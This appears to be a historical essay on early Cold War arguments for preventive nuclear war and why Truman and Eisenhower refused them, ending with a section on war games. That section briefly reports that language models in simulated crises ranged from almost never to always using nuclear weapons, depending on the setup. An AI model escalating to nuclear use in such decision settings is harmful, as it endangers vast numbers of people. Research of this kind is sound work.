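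Writers disagree about how many people held such views. Field calls support for striking first "remarkably widespread" among military and civilian elites. Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist who lived through the debate, later wrote that before 1950 preventive war was a live issue only among "a very small but earnest minority".

The civilians Field cites did not all advocate preventive war. In 1948 William Laurence, the science correspondent of *The New York Times*, proposed telling the Soviet Union to shut down its atomic plants or face all-out nuclear war. Winston Churchill wanted to threaten those plants to force the Soviet Union out of East Germany. The diplomat George Kennan only mused that it might be best for America if the Soviet Union stumbled into a war before it had a large arsenal, and he didn't endorse starting one. Field is more convincing about the political writer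 James Burnham, whom he lists as an advocate of attack. So Brodie was probably closer to the truth about how many advocates there were. But the minority included people who could get their proposals to a president, and that access mattered more than their number.

### Bertrand Russell

The philosopher Bertrand Russell appears on these lists even though people remember him as a campaigner against nuclear weapons. After 1945 he wanted a world government with enough force to prevent wars, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. David Blitz, a philosopher, argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell never publicly called for preventive war. On this reading, Russell wanted the West to threaten war so that the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and hoped the threat would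 make war unnecessary.

Most accusations that Russell urged preventive war rest on a talk he gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. In answer to a question, he said there were three alternatives if the Soviet Union persisted in its aggressive policy: a war before it had atomic bombs, a war after it had them, or submission. He dismissed submission and thought the choice between the other two was clear. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, who was there as a student, recalled decades later that Russell had advocated a nuclear attack. But Russell thought the "if" so important that he corrected the typescript to put the whole condition in italics. Earlier in the talk, he had recommended strengthening the Western alliance, hoping the Soviet Union would see that it couldn't win a war.

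Some of Russell's other statements are harder to excuse. In an October 1945 article, he wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join a Western-led confederation after being given time to reflect, war would be justified and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". The philosopher Douglas Lackey called this a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war. Perkins, another Russell scholar, objects that Russell apparently believed his policy would not require a war.

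By May 1948 Russell no longer thought the Russians would yield without war, as he told Walter Marseille, an American correspondent. He expected such a war to ruin Western Europe for centuries but thought it would be worthwhile "even at such a price", though he hoped he was wrong about the Russians. Because he expected them to refuse, his recommendation to threaten them was much less convincing as a way of preserving peace.

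In September 1945 Russell wrote to a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that this was something "which I should not dream of advocating". American Heritage's review of William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces that clause with an ellipsis, which unfairly makes Russell appear to recommend the war.

Russell himself added to the confusion. In a 1953 letter to *The Nation*, he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a "Communist invention". In a 1959 BBC interview, he said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, but added that he had not advocated nuclear war and had only wanted to put great pressure on the Soviet Union. Blitz thinks years of accusations had worn Russell down and he had lost track of the difference between advocating preventive war and advocating a conditional threat.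 The biographer Ronald Clark thought Russell was trying to hide an embarrassing period. Russell belongs among those who favored a conditional threat, though he was willing to see it carried out and, for at least part of 1948, expected that it would be.

Of all these advocates, Russell came closest to setting out an explicit model. In a 1948 article he listed six possible futures, three with a world war and three without, and considered how likely and how desirable each was. He ranked a peaceful division of the world first, then an early war that America won, then a Soviet victory, and last a war that ended in a draw. He didn't rank the other two, a communist conversion of the West and a Soviet return to capitalism, because he thought they were too unlikely. He also thought a lasting peaceful division was unlikely, but it lasted about four decades and ended in the Soviet return to capitalism.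 His method was sensible, but its conclusions depended on the accuracy of his estimates.

### Leo Szilard

Field also reports that the physicist Leo Szilard pressed for a preventive war to destroy Soviet atomic capability. This is almost certainly a mistake. The claim appears to go back to the historian Marc Trachtenberg's *History and Strategy*, and the main document behind it is a letter Szilard wrote in 1944 to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science. Szilard argued that there could be no peace if two powers had atomic bombs at once, unless "an indissoluble political union" bound them. He therefore saw a need to control all deposits of the raw material, "if necessary by force".

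Someone could stretch that drastic proposal into support for attacking a country that refused inspection. But Szilard was writing before anyone had built a bomb, while the Soviet Union was an American ally, and seizing a uranium mine is very different from launching a nuclear war. He later opposed dropping the bomb on Japan and spent the rest of his life working for arms control. In *The Effect of the Atomic Stalemate* (1955), he assumed that neither America nor Russia wanted an all-out atomic war and looked for a political settlement between them. Unless better evidence turns up, his name should come off the list.

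### Von Neumann's remark

The most famous quotation in the debate is attributed to von Neumann: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He supposedly added that if somebody proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock. The words first appeared in print in *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine dated about two weeks after von Neumann's death. Blair wrote that von Neumann was making the remark in 1950 but named no witness or occasion.

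Later books add nothing to this evidence. Blitz traces the quotation from Poundstone back to a 1980 biography by Steve Heims, and from Heims back to *Life*. *American Heritage* states that *Life* quoted von Neumann in 1950. If so, he was alive to correct it. The computer scientist McCarthy (1980), reviewing Heims's book, complained of loaded adjectives and said Heims often assumed what he had set out to prove about von Neumann's immorality. That is a good reason for caution about Heims's judgments, but he didn't invent this quotation.

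Blair had little reason to invent it either. He wrote admiringly, drew on von Neumann's wife and friends, and published while many colleagues who could have objected were still alive. The exact wording is less certain. Blair reports two similar sayings, that war with the Russians was a question not of whether but of when, and that the question about the hydrogen bomb was when to start calculating. Von Neumann may have liked the formula, or his friends may have changed the stories as they retold them. The remark also sounds like a joke, since four hours would make no military difference. It is decent evidence that he favored preventive war, but a poor guide to how he argued for it.

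Blair reports that von Neumann had "coldly reasoned" that the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently. Von Neumann thought world government was inevitable but could never come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. This argument is very close to what Russell believed, and it doesn't rely on game theory. Blair also says that von Neumann wanted the United States to build more powerful weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any of its own. By 1950 it was too late for that, because the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

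Von Neumann's own words are more reliable and less dramatic. In a 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission, he said that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war. That belief makes up most of the argument for fighting now rather than later, but he concluded in the letter that America should arm as fast as it could. At the 1955 Senate hearing on his appointment to the commission, he described himself as violently anti-communist and a good deal more militaristic than most people.

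He was in a position to press for war. According to Blair, he was the Air Force's principal adviser on nuclear weapons and chaired its panel on ballistic missiles, and the secretary of defense came to the hospital to consult him during his final illness. But in these posts he is known to have helped build weapons. He worked on the first calculations for the hydrogen bomb, and he was the most influential scientist behind the decision to speed up work on long-range missiles. In 1954 those missiles were still years from being ready, so by then he was at least planning for a rivalry that might last.

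### Did anyone see a prisoner's dilemma?

Poundstone's book did a lot to connect von Neumann, preventive war and the prisoner's dilemma in readers' minds. But in a passage that Zagare quotes against Field, Poundstone says it is unlikely that von Neumann or anyone else around 1950 explicitly saw the US-Soviet conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. He finds it more plausible that von Neumann, if he pictured it as a game at all, pictured a zero-sum one. American Heritage's review of the book nonetheless explains Russell's and von Neumann's error by saying that the prisoner's dilemma has no correct answer.

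The dates support Poundstone. If Blair is right, von Neumann wanted to use atomic weapons against the Soviet Union soon after the war ended, several years before Dresher and Flood devised their game. He could have used the game to defend that opinion, but he can't have got the opinion from it.

Treating the rivalry as zero-sum could make war look more attractive, because it leaves out the losses both sides would share. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, reasoned this way in 1961 when he said that the United States would have won if two Americans and one Russian survived. But a zero-sum view alone isn't enough reason to recommend an attack. An adviser would still have to show that attacking would improve their side's position relative to the enemy's, which depends on bombers and targets.

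### The argument inside RAND

John Williams is a better candidate for a link between game theory and preventive war. Hounshell notes that he published *The Compleat Strategyst*, an introduction to game theory for general readers, in 1954. Field describes him as a forceful advocate of destroying the Soviet Union's atomic capability, but doesn't give Williams's reasons, which may not have come from game theory. Williams was also the more cooperative player in the 1950 experiment, so he evidently didn't think that players should always defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

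Brodie, who joined RAND in 1951, rejected preventive war in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959). He had already argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must from then on be to prevent wars. But he could be sympathetic to people who favored preventive war. Gentile quotes a letter he sent Anderson in September 1950, just after the general lost his post, telling him that the incident had put his view before the country more forcefully than anything else could have done. Brodie may only have meant to be kind. As far as anyone has shown, Williams and Brodie were expressing their own opinions, and RAND never advised the Air Force to start a war.

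### Where the arguments came from

Air-power doctrine explains most of what the officers wrote. Anderson's lectures, the Bikini report and the articles in the Air Force journal all claim that bombers get through and must therefore be destroyed on the ground. Pearl Harbor made the argument feel urgent. American planners had counted on time to mobilize industry after a war began, and a surprise atomic attack would take that time away. General Albert Wedemeyer, a member of the Bikini board, told the National War College in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat without warning. Gentile adds that many officers expected the Soviet Union to begin any war this way.

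Anti-communism mattered most to the civilians. Matthews, Russell and von Neumann all thought the Soviet Union stood in the way of a peaceful world, and two of them wanted a world government in its place. Anti-communism also mattered to the officers, because they argued for preventive war on the grounds that the Soviet Union was certain to attack one day.

Field thinks the officers reasoned much as a game theorist would. He quotes the Joint Chiefs' 1947 statement that offense would be "the only general means of defense" in atomic warfare, and treats it as similar to the claim that attacking is a dominant strategy. But a dominant strategy is best whatever the enemy does, and the Joint Chiefs and Anderson had no case without assuming that the enemy would attack. Their reasoning fits the better-now-than-later argument or, in its milder forms, Schelling's model of surprise attack. Officers had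 been thinking along these lines long before anyone wrote down either model.

None of the official proposals that Gentile and Field quote gives payoffs or a probability of the later war, so there was no formal advice for a president to reject. Anderson would have wanted to bomb the Soviet Union even without game theory, though it may have made some people at RAND more comfortable talking coldly about war, and Williams may have used it in arguments that nobody wrote down.

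## The documents: how Truman, Eisenhower and their officials refused

In the spring of 1950, Truman's officials considered starting a war with the Soviet Union and rejected the idea in four paragraphs of *NSC 68*. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the small team that wrote the paper between February and April, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Nitze rejected the idea even though he thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous fall.

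### The case against war in 1950

Nitze's team began by saying it "goes without saying" that Americans generally find preventive war unacceptable, but then gave a fair account of the case for it. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its armies only because that suited it, so America should behave as a country at war. Some added that the free world probably couldn't mobilize properly except in the crisis of war, which the team called a powerful argument "in the light of history". Oddly, neither argument was that war would be better now than later, even though the team warned elsewhere in the paper that a "disastrous situation" might arise in 1954 if nothing changed.

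Their practical objection was that an attack probably wouldn't work. America could attack only with atomic weapons, and the team didn't expect these to make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. Western Europe would then face a long war that would destroy its free institutions and cripple its ability to recover.

This matched what American officers had found a year earlier. Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon led the Joint Chiefs' committee that studied an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, the committee found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would have little effect on the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it by confirming what Soviet propaganda said about America. But the committee thought that nothing else could do serious damage so quickly, and Gentile points out that this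 made striking first look like a credible way to fight. An officer could therefore use the Harmon report to argue either that atomic bombing wouldn't win a war or that the bombers should go early if war was coming.

Besides its practical objection to a surprise attack, *NSC 68* makes a moral one. The team wrote that such an attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". They expected most people to support the war once it began, but feared that responsibility for the attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt whether the war was just or whether the government had honestly tried to avoid it. The team expected these doubts to be more common abroad, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation. They thought this would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after the war, and that victory would bring America little closer to winning the contest of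 ideas.

Much of this is a forecast of other people's reactions, and a calculating adviser could have counted those reactions against an attack. But the team called the considerations imponderable, insisted that they were no less weighty for that, and concluded that they "rule out an attack". An objection that is impossible to weigh but still settles the matter functions as a norm of restraint, even though the team attributed the revulsion to the public and not to themselves.

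They made an exception for an attack that was demonstrably a response to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered", and they wanted American forces ready to strike before the Soviet blow landed, if possible. So they ruled out preventive war but allowed preemption, and they didn't object to using atomic weapons first. An article published by the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, suggests that the two kinds of war don't differ morally in principle, and that preemption is more legitimate because the evidence that the enemy is bound to attack is usually stronger. On this view, part of the objection to preventive war is that nobody can know enough to justify it.

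The team also ruled out the ultimatum that several advocates favored. Without giving a reason, they listed it among "present realities" that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

The team's case against war would have been much weaker without a fourth course to recommend, which was rearmament. The team harshly criticized existing policy and thought it would end in isolation. Isolation might then lead Americans to launch a surprise attack out of desperation, and even if the attack succeeded, they would face the nearly hopeless task of restoring order in Eurasia. But the team believed that American atomic superiority was still restraining the Soviet Union, and that the West could use the time to rearm and keep postponing the danger of 1954. America was spending about 6 percent of its national product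 on the military and could afford far more.

### August and September 1950

The Korean War began two months after *NSC 68* reached Truman, and it brought the argument over preventive war into public view. *What Are We Waiting For*, a study of the controversy, dates Matthews's speech at the Boston shipyard to August 25. Matthews justified his proposal by appealing to the American Revolution, in which, he said, the patriots had started a war with Britain and become "aggressors for freedom" in a holy cause. The example was shrewd, because the usual objection to preventive war was that Americans don't start wars.

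The administration quickly disowned the speech. Matthews kept his job until the following summer, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland. Anderson fared worse. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed him from the Air War College because, by Gentile's account, his newspaper interview had openly challenged the official policy of containing the Soviet Union and terrified the public. Anderson had been teaching officers much the same thing since 1947 without losing his post, so his offense seems to have been telling a reporter.

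Truman made the refusal official on September 1 in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1950), saying, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war." He called it "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". The language is clearly moral, but Truman had practical reasons for using it that evening. He was speaking about Korea, where America was fighting in the name of resisting aggression. Fifty-three of the 59 UN members had backed the effort, and thirty had promised concrete help. He wanted to keep China out of the war and to nearly double the armed forces, to almost three million people. He could hardly keep that support or achieve those aims while his navy secretary was recommending aggression, so the statement would have been useful to him whatever he privately believed.

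Truman wrote in his memoirs that many military men had wanted a preventive war and that the idea was foolish. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he said. Gentile is wary of the memoirs because he thinks Truman projected later ideas about deterrence onto years when American planners were mainly preparing to win a war. Gentile is probably right about the planners, but preparing to win a war doesn't mean deciding to start one, and Truman never adopted the Bikini board's proposal to redefine aggression.

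### Eisenhower in private and in public

Eisenhower came closer to accepting preventive war in private than his public statements suggest. In the 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Powell quotes, Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterrence would drive the country to war or dictatorship. Americans might then have to consider, he wrote, whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. He was considering a possible future and didn't recommend an attack, but the letter shows that he didn't find the idea unthinkable and that the condition he attached to it was practical.

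In March 1954 Eisenhower discussed what a nuclear war would be like as his advisers revised America's aims in case the Soviet Union started a general war. The National Security Council (1954) memorandum of the meeting describes a split among the Joint Chiefs. General Matthew Ridgway of the Army and Admiral Robert Carney of the Navy feared that using the full nuclear arsenal would cause chaos and suffering such as Europe had not known since the Thirty Years War. They couldn't imagine how America would cope with victory or set up a workable occupation, and they wanted planners to consider this when deciding how much to destroy. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman, disagreed.

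Eisenhower rejected their limits with some vehemence. The draft's first aim was a victory that would ensure America's survival "as a free nation", and he wanted to put a period after "victory". He said he would judge any war plan by how much it would hurt the enemy, though he would also consider the harm to America. He doubted that any nation would survive such a war in its present form, and he believed every free country that fought in it, including his own, would become a dictatorship. He admitted his approach might seem brutal, but said America would never enter the war except in retaliation for a heavy Soviet atomic attack. The council then deleted the aims of preventing new totalitarian regimes in enemy territory and of building a peaceful international order.

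This discussion contains little sign of moral inhibition about killing. Eisenhower seems to have concluded that a nuclear war would leave very little worth winning, which was a good reason never to start one. Ridgway and Carney's point about occupation was also an argument against preventive war, though they had raised it for a different purpose. A preventive war is supposed to leave the enemy unable to rebuild its forces, and nobody in the room could explain how America would ensure that.

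In August an NBC reporter asked about preventive war, noting that some of the suggestions for it came from people in high places. Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that a preventive war would have to be a quick police action that averted a terrible cataclysm later. He said nuclear weapons made this impossible, because several cities would lie in ruins and many thousands of people would be dead or mangled. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said. He added that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed it, although such proposals had been reaching him for more than a year.

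Chalmers Roberts of *The Washington Post* noticed that Eisenhower had given only military reasons against preventive war and asked whether there were others. Eisenhower answered with a story from a Conan Doyle novel about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that he had been thrown out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but preventive war was so completely unthinkable "in today's conditions" that he saw no use in listing them. With the joke, he placed the moral reasons among those nobody needs to hear, and "today's conditions" implies that his answer might once have been different, though one can also read him as meaning that the moral reasons were too obvious to state.

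### The end of 1954

The Joint Chiefs argued again that fall that America's advantage over the Soviet Union was temporary. According to the National Security Council (1954) memorandum of a meeting on November 24, Radford warned that once the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons, America could no longer count on Soviet leaders being afraid of a general war. The Chiefs could guarantee an American victory in such a war only until then. They believed that Soviet leaders would eventually force a confrontation, and they expected it by 1959 or 1960 if America only reacted to communist moves.

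This is most of the better-now-than-later argument, but Radford didn't draw the conclusion. He said the Chiefs couldn't suggest specific actions because these would be partly diplomatic and economic. Dulles then drew the conclusion himself, saying that nothing America did in Indochina or China would stop the growth of Soviet atomic power, so stopping it "meant action against Russia". He guessed that the military really wanted to tell the Soviets to restore Czechoslovakia's freedom by a certain date "or else", and asked whether that was correct. Radford responded by describing a conversation with a French general about North Africa.

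Eisenhower became impatient. He said repeatedly that he saw no fundamental disagreement and that they had been discussing operations, not policy. He pointed out that if America was going to be in as much trouble by 1960 as Radford predicted, the Soviet Union wouldn't need a war to get what it wanted. He may have missed the disagreement or pretended to miss it. Either way, he never asked the council to choose between Radford's view and Dulles's.

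In December the council's planners included the refusal in a draft, NSC 5440 (National Security Council, 1954). They accepted Dulles's premise that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. But they wrote, without explaining why, that starting such action was not acceptable to America or its major allies. Ten paragraphs later they added that America and its allies had to "reject the concept of preventive war" and do nothing meant to provoke war.

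The draft does contain reasons, but the planners put them in brackets, which suggests that they hadn't all agreed on the wording. One reason was that if America acted provocatively, its own people might not support using force when it became necessary. The other was that if Soviet leaders believed America was bent on war, they might feel forced to start one. Both reasons are practical, and the second is a version of the fear Schelling later modeled. The council adopted the final version of the policy, NSC 5501, in January 1955.

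### Striking first in a crisis

Neither president's refusal committed America to letting the Soviet Union strike first. Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, planned to use nearly everything it had at once if war came. In March 1954 its officers explained to visitors from other services how up to 735 bombers could attack together. A Navy captain who was there concluded in his notes that the Soviet Union would be "a smoking, radiating ruin" within two hours. The historian David Rosenberg later published the notes. When somebody asked how the plan fitted the principle that America never strikes first, General Curtis LeMay, the commander, said the principle sounded fine but didn't match American history. He said he wasn't advocating a preventive war, but he believed that America would strike first if an enemy pushed it far enough into a corner.

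Eisenhower also considered this option. In January 1956 he heard an official estimate of the damage that America would suffer in a nuclear war, including one in which it had a month's warning. He wrote in his diary that the only way to reduce the losses would be a surprise attack on the Soviet Union during that month. He noted that this would be against American traditions and seemed impossible, because Congress would have to meet in secret and declare war before the session ended. These private objections, one moral or at least traditional and the other constitutional, are better evidence of restraint than anything he said at the news conference, because he believed an attack would save American lives.

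Officials did their most detailed work on a first strike in 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening Western access to Berlin. The existing war plan called for one enormous attack on the Soviet Union and its allies, which would have killed more than half of the Soviet population. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought this plan was useless to a president in a dispute over a city. In a September memorandum to Kennedy's military adviser, he outlined a much smaller surprise attack on about 88 bomber and missile targets. He thought this might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens at first and could destroy nearly all the weapons able to reach America. But if even a few of those weapons survived, millions of Americans might die. The attack also couldn't reliably protect Western Europe from the Soviet Union's many shorter-range missiles.

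Kaysen's plan was for a crisis that was already turning into a war, and he wasn't recommending that Kennedy start one. Still, it is the closest thing to formal advice in the American record, because Kaysen specified the targets and estimated the deaths. The journalist Fred Kaplan later reported that when Kaysen described the study to Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and close adviser, Sorensen shouted that Kaysen was crazy and that people like him shouldn't be around. Kennedy was calmer and asked his generals whether a surprise attack could succeed. The crisis eased before he had to decide.

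### Norms or prudence

Some scholars think moral beliefs explain why America didn't attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), written at the University of Maryland for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, concludes that the most important reason America didn't exploit its nuclear monopoly was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, in a 2007 book on preventive war and American democracy, similarly argues that a norm against preventive war restrained both Truman and Eisenhower. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo*, from the same year, is about a different norm, against using nuclear weapons at all. She thinks it was still weak in the early 1950s and grew stronger over time. *NSC 68* fits this, since it condemned surprise attack but accepted using the bomb first in an emergency.

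Other scholars put more weight on the military balance. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, for example, has shown that officials closely followed the shift in relative power between 1949 and 1954, and that some of them seriously considered acting before America lost its lead. On this view, presidents held back because they thought the risks of attacking outweighed the likely gains.

These explanations make different predictions about the years from 1950 to 1954. If Truman refused only because America was too weak to win, the refusal should have softened as American power grew. A firm norm should have produced the same answer however many bombs there were. American power certainly did grow. Declassified figures put the American stockpile at about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and about 1,700 in 1954, and by then the country had also tested the hydrogen bomb. This is how the two policy papers and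 Eisenhower's own remarks describe the prospects:

| | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an American attack | The Soviet Union fights on | Massive damage to the communist bloc |
| Soviet response | Occupy most or all of Eurasia | Devastate America's allies and seriously damage America |
| Main practical objection | America might not win | Winning might not be worth it |

By November 1954 the Joint Chiefs were telling Eisenhower that America would win, and he still wasn't interested in preventive war. This counts against the simplest version of the prudence explanation. But prudence can still account for every refusal, because the practical reasons changed from the weakness of American weapons to the power of both sides' weapons.

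This defense predicts little if it can find a practical reason at any level of strength. If prudence was all that mattered, a president should have been most tempted when America already had a large arsenal and the Soviet Union could still do it little harm, probably around 1953. The proposals from the Doolittle committee, the Air Force and the Advanced Study Group all date from between spring 1953 and May 1954, as does Eisenhower's letter about duty to future generations. Prudence would lead us to expect this cluster, at least for the people making proposals, whereas a fixed norm would not. But prudence has more trouble explaining why no president accepted a proposal.

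Secret documents are better evidence of moral belief than speeches, because officials had less reason to perform in them. *NSC 68* was secret, and it includes the moral objection to preventive war. After hearing the Advanced Study Group's ideas in May 1954, Ridgway wrote a memorandum calling preventive war contrary to every principle on which the nation had been founded. His Army stood to lose money and importance if the bombers took over, but he could have defended its interests without mentioning the nation's founding. Eisenhower, by contrast, gave practical reasons in public, where moral ones would have pleased nearly everybody, so he probably meant the practical ones.

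Some evidence fits neither explanation well. Americans have not always been so reluctant to start wars. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names James Polk, Abraham Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt among the presidents who launched preemptive actions. The same study suggests that preventive war was never seriously considered partly because George Kennan had argued that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler. The argument for fighting now rather than later depends on a later war being likely, and Kennan's view of Stalin made one seem less likely. Official estimates were similar. The conclusions of *NSC 68* repeat an earlier finding that Soviet leaders probably did not intend to attack at that time. NSC 5440 describes a deliberate Soviet war as unlikely within five years, provided the West stayed strong. Eisenhower's disagreement with Radford can therefore be read as a disagreement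 about how likely a later war was.

*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the leading theories and histories all fail to explain some of America's important nuclear choices, and the refusal to start a preventive war is still hard to explain. Truman's officials had a practical objection and a moral one and treated each as sufficient, so we can't tell which they would have kept if they'd had to give one up. Prudence explains more in Eisenhower's case. He was willing to consider starting a war when the costs of peace looked unbearable, and he dismissed the idea when he thought about what the war would do. But he also seems to have felt that Americans didn't launch surprise attacks, which helped keep preventive war from becoming a real choice for him.

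### How officials said no

Officials mostly rejected preventive war before anyone had made a detailed case for it. Nitze's team opened by treating the objection to it as self-evident, and the planners of 1954 called an attack unacceptable and moved on. In the summer of 1953, Eisenhower had three teams argue for competing strategies toward the Soviet Union in Project Solarium, but none was assigned to argue for preventive war. An option that no staff is working on gets no budget, timetable or supporters whose careers depend on it. But nobody has to examine the reasons for rejecting it either, and those reasons may be out of date by the time a crisis comes.

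Civilian control mattered because the officers accepted it. The Joint Chiefs had told Truman that striking first was a political decision, and in 1954 Radford told Eisenhower that time was running out but wouldn't say what to do with it. When Radford did recommend at the November meeting that America support the Arabs against the French in North Africa, Dulles asked him sharply whether that wasn't a political decision and the State Department's responsibility. The officers who wanted war therefore had to persuade civilians. Anderson's dismissal had made it risky for them to appeal to the public instead, but it didn't stop them from making proposals in private.

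The allies had something close to a veto, since many American bombers depended on bases in their countries, and the planners of 1954 wrote that the whole strategy required their cooperation. In December 1953 Dulles (1953) recorded that Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, and Anthony Eden, his foreign secretary, were afraid America would do something "morally repellant to most of the world". They were discussing an atomic response to a new communist attack, which is easier to justify than a preventive war, and even then they wanted America to wait for public opinion to develop. Radford complained that America had in effect given Britain and France a veto on its actions over Indochina.

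Rivalry among the services also helped. The Air Force had the most to gain from a strategy of sudden atomic attack, and the Army and Navy had good reasons to look for flaws in it. Ridgway and Carney found a large one when they asked about occupation, a question that a president advised only by bomber commanders might never have heard.

Delay was sometimes simply logistical. When the National Security Council discussed what to do if the communists attacked again in Korea, Radford explained that the American commander would need 22 hours to launch an atomic attack, which left ample time to get the president's permission. Eisenhower worried less about the mechanics than about getting the public in other free countries to understand who had started the fighting. The 22 hours would also have allowed time for second thoughts, although nobody had designed the delay for that purpose.

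Delay favored peace more strongly on the larger question of preventive war. Each postponement weakened the case for attacking because the Soviet Union was growing stronger. Officials could reject preventive war without winning the argument, by putting it off until the Soviet Union was too strong to attack. Later in the decade, a National Security Council report repeated that preventive war was not acceptable to America or its major allies, in a paragraph that already treated the two sides as being in "relative nuclear parity".

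## Simulated crises played by people and by language models

While presidents were refusing to start a nuclear war, American officials and researchers were simulating one in war games. These games can't show what leaders would do with real cities at stake, but they let organizations put different players in the same crisis, now including large language models. American officials have generally been very reluctant to use nuclear weapons in the games. Language models have ranged from almost never using them to using them every time, and how researchers set up the crisis seems to matter at least as much as which model they choose.

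### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND built rival games with the same name, the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares them. The mathematicians' version came first. Olaf Helmer, one of its main designers, had doubted whether the United States could have a utility function. He hoped such a game could predict the consequences of an American strategy. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, trading goods, forming alliances and moving military forces. The rules specified the exact effects of a hydrogen-bomb attack. In one case, the target lost 50 percent of its capital and 30 percent of both its population and its military strength.

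These players used nuclear weapons freely. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and a third player, representing a fictional version of the Middle East, then occupied both. The last game covered about two simulated years and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous and wrote their own version, in which players relied on judgment and on what they knew about each country's history and politics. This game never went nuclear. W. P. Davison later wrote that people who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in print usually became as cautious when they played as the leaders they had criticized.

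The article argues that realism made the difference because it engaged the players' emotions and so their moral judgment, even though nobody in either game seems to have argued that nuclear weapons were immoral. This is possible, but the games also had different players and rules, so we can't tell how much realism contributed. The mathematicians' table of losses may be enough to explain the difference, because it reduced a hydrogen-bomb attack to a known and limited loss, which a player trying to win has little reason to avoid inflicting.

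### American officials in imaginary crises

In September 1961, while Kaysen was working on his plan for a first strike, Schelling ran games about Berlin for the officials who would have to manage the real crisis. The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) lists one game from September 8 to 11 and another at Camp David that began on September 29. The first had two teams of about four, with players from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House.

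Schelling had expected it to be easy to write scenarios that led to the brink of nuclear war. He told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the first crisis game he took part in was meant to study what would happen at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, because everyone assumed the fighting would go nuclear so quickly that the important decisions would be made there. Over many games, hardly anything happened at the headquarters. The organizers fed the teams false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. Schelling concluded that senior officials "couldn't even in a game bring themselves to be the least bit reckless".

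He thought they also expected the Soviets to behave the same way. Given that expectation, waiting is also the better choice in his model of surprise attack. They also believed that American and Soviet troops should never shoot at each other, which kept most crises far below the nuclear level.

Other games escalated more readily. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three RAND games about European crises set in the late 1960s. RAND researchers were among the players. The American team usually began with small steps, and the Soviet team matched them. The Americans then decided that small steps were useless and jumped to large ones.

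Averch and Lavin blamed much of this on the design. The teams could communicate only through messages that the organizers screened, so a diplomatic note without a military move tended to look like weakness. Teams that waited often lost their better options. Averch and Lavin thought a real crisis might escalate much more slowly, and they warned that such games have "poor predictive qualities". Their warning applies even more strongly to games in which a player can only pick an action from a list, as language models usually do.

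The broadest evidence on officials comes from Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, a study of the records of American war games from 1958 to 1972. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives the number of games, out of 26, in which players offered each kind of reason for not using nuclear weapons:

| Reason | Games |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons would not be useful | 9 |
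| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

In one game, the designers made small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could, but the American players still didn't see how using them would prevent further attacks. This fits the prudence explanation of presidents' restraint better than the moral one.

The counts are rough. Ludvik considers about a quarter of the classifications of the players' remarks debatable. He also complains that the scenario is often too poorly known to judge whether restraint was surprising, since players wouldn't need a special reason to avoid using an atomic bomb in a minor crisis. And officials who thought a nuclear attack was obviously wrong might not have said so, much as Eisenhower saw no need to list his moral reasons at a news conference.

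Ordinary people seem less cautious. Undergraduates at Stanford University played similar games in the 1960s, and according to Ludvik they were much less restrained than the officials. Survey experiments also cast doubt on the idea that the American public shares a norm against nuclear use. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published experiments in 2013 that asked Americans about using nuclear weapons in hypothetical conflicts, and Sagan and Valentino followed them in 2017 with a scenario about a war with Iran. But as the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* points out, the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

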